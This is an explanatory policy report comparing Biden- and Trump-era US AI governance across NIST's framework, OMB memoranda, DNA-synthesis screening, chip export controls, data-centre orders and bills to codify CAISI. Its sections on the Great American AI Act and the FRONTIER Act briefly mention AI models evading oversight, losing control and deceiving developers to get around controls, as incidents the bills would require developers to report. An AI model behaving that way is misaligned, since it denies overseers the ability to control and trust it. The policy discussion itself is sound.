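The Action Plan recommends that NIST revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", in the wording of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page.

The framework clearly refers to diversity, equity, and inclusion. One heading under Govern gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and an item under Map asks for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. References to misinformation and climate change are harder to find. The framework's first part, which explains AI risks, uses neither term, though it mentions harm to the environment and the planet several times, along with the energy that large-scale computing uses.

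NIST could delete the passages on diversity without impairing any of the framework's four functions. A broader reading of the instruction would also affect the section on fairness, one of seven characteristics that NIST expects of trustworthy AI. That section covers "equality and equity", but much of it is technical. For example, it warns that unrepresentative samples cause systematic errors even when no one is prejudiced. Removing such warnings would make the framework less useful for catching ordinary mistakes.

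In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST's website still listed a revised version of the framework as "in progress". It is unclear whether NIST finished the revision that autumn. NIST had always intended to review the framework by 2028, so some revision would probably have come under any president.

### OMB's memoranda

OMB's rules bind federal agencies but not the companies that sell to them. Biden's OMB issued M-24-10, a memorandum on using AI, in March 2024 and M-24-18, on buying it, that September. Trump's OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April 2025.

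Biden's rules for agencies' use of AI rested on Executive Order 14110 and two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Both statutes required OMB to issue guidance, so revoking the order did not end OMB's duty to have such guidance. The yearly inventories of AI uses also predate Biden's order. Trump first ordered them in December 2020, Congress later wrote them into law, and Biden never revoked Trump's order.

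The table compares OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) with its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025).

| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | One in every agency | One in every agency |
| Inventory of AI uses | Public, updated yearly | Public, updated yearly |
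| AI under stricter rules | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Required practices | Nine for both kinds, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven for all high-impact AI |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| If a system does not comply | Stop using it | Stop using it |
| Waivers | Allowed if a practice would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations | Allowed on the same grounds |
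| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, temporary and certified by the chief AI officer |

M-24-10 and its 2025 replacement both allow waivers, and the test for granting one is almost word for word the same. Under both memoranda, the chief AI officer has to make the decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and reconsider it every year. The law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, nevertheless lists waivers among the key differences.

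The change of categories matters more. Biden's OMB called AI rights-impacting if its output was the main basis for a decision about someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services. It called AI safety-impacting if it could seriously affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Trump's OMB merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, which Friedler and Selbst conclude covers largely the same systems.

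However, the newer definition no longer includes effects on climate and the environment. Each memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be covered, and the newer list omits election infrastructure, emotion detection, child custody decisions and a range of school uses, such as detecting cheating. The definition still includes access to education, so some of these uses may count as high-impact, but agencies must determine that themselves.

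M-25-21 also makes it easier to take a listed use out of the stricter rules. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that the presumption was wrong, after a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, another official can make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, though the chief AI officer can reverse it. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each decision.

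M-24-10's required practices had applied for only four months when OMB rescinded them, and agencies then had a year to put the new ones in place, which left a gap between the two sets of requirements. It is unclear whether agencies met the April 2026 deadline.

Under both Biden and Trump, the memorandum on buying AI extended the rules for using it to certain purchases. Biden's M-24-18 applied M-24-10's practices to purchases that affected rights or safety, and Trump's M-25-22 requires contracts for high-impact uses to comply with M-25-21. The main addition in 2025 was what Hunton calls a strong preference for American-made AI.

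Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, presented the rewrite as a fix for "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House (2025) announcement. Outside readers mostly noticed how much of Biden's guidance remained. Brookings titled its piece *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Federation of American Scientists also found similar elements, in a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency.

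### A benefits tool under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency wants software that reviews people receiving disability payments and recommends whose payments to stop, and officials usually follow its recommendations. M-24-10 presumes that such a tool is rights-impacting, and M-25-21 presumes that it is high-impact, so the agency has to follow the required practices under either memo.

| What the agency has to do | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
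|---|---|---|
| Justify the tool | Show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives and that the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks | Compare expected benefits with the existing process; an official signs to accept the risk |
| Test it before use | Yes | Yes |
| Have someone outside the development team review it | Yes | Yes |
| Compare its accuracy across demographic groups | Yes | Not explicitly required |
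| Consult people | Affected communities, including underserved ones | Users and the public, where appropriate |
| Tell recipients that AI contributed to stopping their payments | Yes | Not required |
| Offer human review of a decision | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Let people choose a human instead of the AI | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |

The tool might, for example, wrongly recommend stopping payments for 4% of recipients in one ethnic group and 8% in another. M-24-10 would require the agency to look for that difference, and to reduce it if it led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or made the service less equitable. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the tool for decisions.

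Under M-25-21, the agency has to describe any data on legally protected groups and document possible effects on civil rights. Once the tool is running, staff have to watch for effects that may violate civil rights laws. But the agency could do all this without calculating the two error rates.

Even if it did calculate them, officials might not treat the difference as a legal problem. American law recognises a form of discrimination called disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. In Executive Order 14281, Trump declared that the doctrine "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst reply that this is not current law. They add that disparate impact matters much more for algorithms than intentional discrimination does. This example shows why, since nobody chose to treat the two groups differently.

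M-25-21 keeps the right to human review, but dropping the notice requirement also weakens that right. Someone who does not know that software recommended stopping their payments is less likely to challenge its reasoning. Other laws may still entitle them to an explanation of the decision, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to mention the AI.

M-24-10's requirement to offer a human alternative had its own gaps. It applied only "where practicable," which left agencies room to refuse. It did not cover tools used only to detect fraud, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive it if it would cause the agency undue hardship.

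### The order on ideological bias

In April 2025, OMB removed the words "equity" and "bias" from its rules on using AI. That July, on the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which addresses bias in a different sense and covers large language models that agencies buy. It sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

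OMB issued instructions for applying the principles on 11 December 2025. Its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, requires every new contract for a language model to include terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract.

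Every vendor has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, which often covers its training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to complain about biased answers

An agency can ask for more if it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public. It might request the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, or the results of tests that check whether the model treats pairs of similar political questions alike. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's regulations. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. The rules expire after two years unless OMB's director extends them.

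These requirements are lighter than the order's title suggests. Most large developers already publish the four basic items, so they could meet the minimum mostly by sending existing documents, although Friedler had called the policy heavy-handed in July 2025. The government does not itself test the models for neutrality. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

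The order still shows that the administration was willing to attach conditions to AI when it cared about the result. A vendor has to provide evidence about political slant to win a language model contract, but M-25-21 does not require similar evidence that a benefits tool is equally accurate for different groups.

### New standards for agents and testing

In February 2026, NIST's CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, some of which had proved easy to hijack in its earlier tests. In July, NIST opened its public platform for grading models.

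Both projects continue the kind of work Biden gave NIST. They also respond to the lack of agreed ways to measure AI risk, which NIST listed in 2023 among the main obstacles to managing it. Agencies have the same problem, since M-25-21 requires them to test high-impact AI before using it but leaves them to choose most of the methods. NIST's standards could help, but NIST cannot make anyone adopt them, and better measurement would not restore the duty to compare demographic groups.

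### Whether the protections against discrimination were the real loss

Friedler and Selbst provide the best evidence on both sides of this question. They found the continuity between the two memoranda on agencies' use of AI more striking than the differences. Friedler helped write Biden's version and so had a reason to see it as a lasting achievement, but a comparison of the texts supports the finding. Four of the six practices that Executive Order 14110 asked OMB to consider survive in some form in M-25-21: consulting the public, checking data, monitoring systems in use and offering human review.

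The other two were reducing discriminatory effects and telling people about the use of AI. Friedler and Selbst think Trump's OMB more likely cut some passages to weaken the protections against discrimination than only to save words, though the second explanation is possible because M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10. Their reading is convincing because OMB removed "equity" and "bias" completely and Trump issued an order on disparate impact.

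An agency can now complete all the required steps without checking whether its tool makes more mistakes about one group than another. The civil-rights critics are right about this, and keeping chief AI officers and inventories does not fix it. But people affected by federal AI still have some safeguards, because M-25-21 requires an agency to test a benefits tool that could cause harm, to have someone independent review it and to stop using it if it does not comply.

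The practical effect of losing M-24-10's duties on discrimination is also harder to judge than the change in the written rules, because the duties were binding for four months, too short to show whether agencies would have taken them seriously. They also did not cover private employers and landlords, whose use of AI was left to other parts of Biden's order.

The two laws behind the memoranda help explain what lasted. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue guidance that addresses civil rights, and requires agencies to publish plans for following it every two years until 2036. Congress did not specify how strong the protection against discrimination had to be. For that, Biden's OMB relied on presidential orders, including a 2023 order on racial equity that supplied its definition of algorithmic discrimination. Trump revoked that order and Executive Order 14110 in the same bulk repeal.

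## Gene-synthesis screening, chip exports and data centres

Analysts who saw continuity between Biden and Trump often cited policies other than model testing. The Diplomat, for instance, pointed to chip controls and data centres, and the National Taxpayers Union called biosecurity a bipartisan concern. Trump replaced Biden's main measure in each of these three areas, but he kept much more of Biden's policy on synthetic DNA than of his policies on chips and data centres.

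### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A laboratory can order a gene from a company that builds DNA to a customer's specification. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week. Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA. Someone could misuse either source to build a dangerous virus or toxin.

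A careful supplier handles an order in several steps:

1. It checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.
2. It compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", such as genes from dangerous pathogens.
3. If it finds a match, it investigates further before deciding whether to ship.
4. It reports suspicious orders to the authorities.
5. It keeps a record of the order and the sequence.

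Records of gene-synthesis orders matter because a buyer can split a dangerous sequence into pieces that look harmless. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter from June 2026, argues that records would let investigators trace a threat to its source even when no single order raised concern.

Gene-synthesis screening long predates Executive Order 14110. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced it in 2009, and the Department of Health and Human Services published guidance the following year. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that the department updated this guidance in 2023 but never made it binding. Most commercial suppliers had committed to screening through the consortium, but buyers could still order from a supplier that had not.

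### Biden's framework and its replacement

Biden used research funding to put pressure on those suppliers. In April 2024 the White House science office published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which Executive Order 14110 had called for. Recipients of federal money for life-science research could buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, only from companies that followed the framework. A supplier could legally ignore it, but would lose those customers.

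Suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on an online forum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticised the framework for relying on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

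The framework survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110 by only a few months. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The government's web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, then carried a notice that a new version would follow. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says the May order countermanded the funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain.

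Trump still wanted screening. In the same order he asked for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover work that receives no federal money, which Biden's framework had not reached. In July 2025 the Action Plan recommended stronger rules than Biden's. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, every institution receiving federal money for scientific research would have to use suppliers with robust screening and customer checks. The White House also wanted "enforcement mechanisms" instead of voluntary attestation. But agencies could not enforce anything without a new framework, and they waited another fifteen months for it.

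The government issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, eighteen months after Trump's order. Wang (2026) describes the main change in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the journal *Science*. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, until about 11 October 2027, so the government was still phasing in the policy in December 2026.

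The biosecurity experts Wang quotes mostly welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that suppliers need to screen only sequences of at least 50 bases (the chemical letters of DNA), so someone could order shorter fragments from several companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old machines.

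Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only in the United States. This may matter less because foreign suppliers will need approval to sell to American researchers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. A more immediate problem is that NIST must do much of the work of carrying out the policy but received no matching budget. Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time. CAISI had already faced this problem with its tasks under the Action Plan.

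The largest gap is that a private buyer with no federal grant can still use a supplier that does not screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close this gap. A bill described by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to write rules requiring all "covered providers" to screen, whoever their customers are.

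Gene synthesis is the best example of continuity outside model testing. Trump discarded Biden's framework but kept its aim and its method of influencing suppliers through the researchers who buy from them. He also replaced self-attestation with government approval. The eighteen-month wait weakens the case for continuity, because screening that applies only on paper does not stop dangerous orders.

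It is also a poor guide to the future of model testing, because screening has supporters who need not agree about AI. Hopkins found that screening has backing from both parties on national-security grounds and from companies that want binding rules. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* gives one reason for the industry's support: suppliers that already screen would gain an advantage over those that do not. Frontier developers have less to gain from compulsory tests, which could delay their products.

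### The diffusion rule

Biden's administration had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended licensing worldwide through the AI diffusion rule. Its purpose was to keep chips from reaching China through other countries while letting allies buy freely.

The rule divided countries into three tiers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the top tier, 18 close allies and partners, faced no restrictions. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The middle tier covered all other countries, where buyers could obtain chips only up to a national cap.

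Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the cap as 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. This was equivalent to about 50,000 high-end chips per country, so each such chip counted for roughly

790,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 15,800 TPP

A middle-tier country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, so most universities and hospitals were exempt. A company based in a middle-tier country could also buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met security requirements and obtained trusted status.

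BIS also used the rule to impose the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The controls covered advanced closed models, and developers could still publish open weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials objected that it would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". They told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it. The announcement also included new guidance on preventing the diversion of chips and on the risks of letting Chinese companies use American chips to train AI models.

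### A repeal without a repeal

The formal repeal took another eighteen months, and the delay confused companies about a restriction that Trump wanted to keep. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, including their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In the diffusion rule, BIS moved part of this requirement into the new worldwide licensing system. BIS later promised not to enforce that system, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

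BIS answered that question only on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still needed a licence because the requirement predated the diffusion rule. Quartz (2026) reported that the concern was whether Chinese companies had already bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences. Announcing that it would not enforce the diffusion rule was quicker for BIS than repealing it, but made the remaining law harder to follow.

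Meanwhile, the administration made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. It allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in July 2025. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licences for chips like the more powerful H200 case by case, where it had presumed it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers have to show that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote use. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 (BIS, 2026).

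In September 2025 BIS extended controls on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, but in November it suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

These decisions fit poorly with the Action Plan's proposals for stricter enforcement. According to AGORA's copy of the plan, these included more checks on how buyers use chips in countries with a high risk of diversion. The plan also proposed location checks, which could reveal that a smuggled chip was in China, but not that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia.

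### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS addressed the renting of computing power in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS has long held that remote access, including to rented computing power, is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule mostly avoids the question of whether renting is an export by controlling the hardware. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

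Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. Using the diffusion rule's figures, that is about 760 high-end chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Suppose a data centre in Japan plans to rent 1,000 such chips to a Chinese company. They add up to 15.8 million TPP, so a supplier that knows about the plan needs a licence. If the data centre rents out only 500, the total is 7.9 million and this part of the rule does not apply. The operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

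The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-headquartered buyers. All five countries were in Biden's middle tier. Trump's officials complained in 2025 about treating friendly countries as second-class, but have now restored licensing for some of them because of the same worry about diversion.

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Controls in December 2026 |
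|---|---|---|
| Close allies | No restrictions on sales to 18 countries | No general licence requirement |
| Other countries | Worldwide licensing, with national caps | Licences for certain groups of countries and five more; no national caps |
| Sales to China | Refusal presumed | Case-by-case review of some chips, including the H200 |
| Chinese companies using chips abroad | No training of advanced AI for countries of concern; general business use allowed | Licence needed for chips in data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP |
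| Model weights | Controls on advanced closed models | Controls removed |

The last row is surprising because the Commerce Department deleted its published export category for model weights five months after it used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The department can still send private letters like the one to Anthropic, but developers have lost a written rule they could check in advance.

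The November rule was also unusual in its authorship. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Commerce Department had already lost the lead on cyber benchmarks to the NSA that June. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. That scandal therefore probably explains the rule's timing better than the Action Plan does.

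The November repeal kept only part of Biden's diffusion rule, namely an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule covering foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The older restrictions on Chinese companies also remained, and both presidents wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. But they disagreed about whether selling chips to China helped or harmed that aim, and Trump's own policy changed direction several times. Chip exports are therefore evidence that export powers and the rivalry with China lasted, but only weak evidence that Trump continued Biden's policy.

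### Two orders on data centres

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure, on 14 January 2025. It required the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites that private companies could lease for very large data centres. Trump did not include it in his bulk repeal six days later, but he revoked it with Executive Order 14318 on 23 July, the day he published the Action Plan. Both presidents wanted companies to build faster, partly by using federal land.

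They attached very different conditions to that help. Biden expected developers to pay the full cost of their projects, bring enough new clean power online to meet their data centres' needs, and follow high labour standards. Developers also had to avoid raising electricity prices for other customers, and agencies had to consider the effects on the environment and nearby communities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) dismisses these conditions as "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The climate part is fair, since clean power was central to Biden's order, but the description leaves out the protections for workers and electricity customers.

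Trump offered public money and faster permits instead. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* lists loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output among the possible forms of support. Projects can qualify if they need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Agencies must also look for existing exemptions from full environmental review and create new ones. The Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) covers equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power and omits Biden's clean-power and labour conditions.

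A company might, for example, want to build a 300-megawatt data centre on federal land and power it with new gas turbines without capturing their carbon emissions. Biden's order would have required the company to find cleaner power in order to lease the site. Under Trump's order, the project is large enough to qualify for financial support, and the turbines count as eligible equipment.

The Trump administration kept the Biden-era aim of building more data centres on federal land, but not the main conditions attached to it. REGlobal's *Federal Action to Fuel Data Center Boom* calls the July order a significant policy shift, which is accurate for energy and environmental policy. Both presidents supported data centres, as The Diplomat pointed out, but this is weak evidence for continuity in AI governance, because almost any government that wants a large AI industry will try to provide land and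 power for it.

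## Attempts to put the testing body into law

CAISI survived a change of president because Commerce Secretaries of both parties chose to keep it. Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to make keeping it a legal duty, but by early December 2026 none of their bills appeared to have become law.

Few members of Congress openly oppose writing the office into statute. Members disagree about how much money the office needs, whether developers should have to accept outside audits, and whether a federal law should override state AI laws.

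### What helps a federal body outlast a president

A statute is the most obvious protection for a testing body, because a president cannot repeal one by order. The body also needs money that its parent agency cannot quietly spend on something else, which usually means its own line in the budget. Career staff keep the work going when political appointees leave. Outside users, such as companies or other agencies, can lobby against cuts to work they depend on.

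In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period, although political scientists had once described government agencies as close to immortal. Lewis modelled the risk of termination over each agency's life and found that political turnover was one of the main causes, with the risk rising once opponents of the politicians who had created the agency took power. In a 2004 article, Lewis found that agencies designed to limit the president's control lasted longer than others.

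That second finding doesn't prove that the design saved them. Congress tends to protect agencies that already have broad support, and that support may explain their survival. Termination is also a crude measure of decline, since neither AISI's change of name nor an order to stop publishing would be likely to count as one.

Executive orders are less fragile than their legal status suggests. Biden, for example, left in place Trump's 2020 order requiring agencies to inventory their AI. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower's study of how long orders issued between 1937 and 2013 stayed in force, found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order if they were ideologically distant from the president who had signed it. Executive Order 14110 was much more likely to be revoked, since Trump had campaigned against it, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

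A statute alone is not enough to keep such a body open. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972, but the office closed after Congress stopped funding it in 1995 without repealing the law.

CAISI's main strength is that frontier developers, who use it, and some senators want it to continue. No statute establishes it, its share of NIST's funding has a maximum but no minimum, and its budget can support only a few dozen staff.

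### The bills of 2024

In April 2024 senators from both parties, including Maria Cantwell (Democrat, Washington) and Todd Young (Republican, Indiana), introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have authorised AISI and directed it to develop voluntary standards and tests. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July. In September, nine months before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name, the House Science Committee approved a different version that would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

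That October, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to put the testing body into law by the end of the year. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The simplest explanation is that the sponsors ran out of time to reconcile two different texts. The November election probably made passage harder. Republicans were about to take control of the Senate and the White House, and had little reason to make a body created under Biden permanent before Trump could decide what to do with it.

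Young and Cantwell tried again in 2026 with S. 3952, which would codify the renamed center and tell it to develop voluntary testing standards.

### The Obernolte bill

The bill that got furthest in 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

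H.R. 9363, the text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered, would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, keeping the initials CAISI. The bill would add the center to the 2020 law that called for NIST's AI risk framework.

The main difficulty was money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount is twice what CAISI had in 2026, but about a quarter less than the $27 million the Trump administration itself requested for 2027. It is also less than the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimated even a limited version of the Action Plan's tasks would cost. At the think tank's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, $20 million would pay for 57 people and leave nothing for computing.

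Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, which is more than the think tank's estimate for a fully equipped center. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying the right numbers were not yet clear. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported a higher amount but wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

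An authorisation permits spending, but Congress provides the money separately through annual appropriations, which can be lower than the authorised amount or, less often, higher. Even the $100 million amendment would not have guaranteed CAISI any funding.

The bill to write the center into law won every vote in committee, partly because the committee put off deciding what that would cost. The bill still needed votes in the full House and Senate, and there was no sign of either by early December.

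### The Great American AI Act

Three weeks before that committee vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much larger proposal. The 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act would write CAISI into law, impose new duties on developers, and limit state laws. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

The draft took its CAISI text from Young and Cantwell's bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and competitors' AI systems.

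The duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), each would have to publish a framework explaining how it judges and manages "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of model weights and the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model evades oversight.

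Biden's reporting requirement had covered some of the same subjects, but developers would now have to tell the public as well as the government, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day. A full year of maximum fines would be less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, so the penalty would matter more to a developer near the threshold than to the largest ones.

Under the draft bill, developers would report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Until then, CAISI had tested models itself, by agreement with their developers. The bill would also have it supervise private auditors whom developers could not refuse.

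### The three-year bar on state laws

For three years, the draft federal law would preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. For example, a state could not require a developer to publish a summary of its training data, as California does, but it could restrict a landlord's use of AI to choose tenants.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

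The bar drew opposition from both sides. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group had already begun an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's home state. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but did not think it justified overriding state safeguards.

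Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance as written because of its preemption clause. The verdict is useful because Bullock wanted a federal law. Bullock's objection was to a single clause that the sponsors could narrow, and they tried to do so within weeks.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as the legislative text for one part of the June draft.

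Whether the bill covers a company depends on how much it spends on AI research and development, and larger developers have heavier duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties include publishing model cards (descriptions of a model and its tests), managing risks under a written framework, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill would cover only a "handful" of companies.

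It would also create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the Under Secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks
- licensing and oversight of auditors
- criteria for deciding when a developer has substantially modified a model

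Developers would have to report four kinds of critical incident: theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The last two are close to the evasion of human control named in Biden's order. Developers would not have to report deception that testers had deliberately set up in an evaluation.

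The June draft gave the licensing job to CAISI. The FRONTIER Act gives it to the new Under Secretary, so Congress could pass the act and still leave CAISI without a secure legal basis of its own. H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 address CAISI's legal basis more directly.

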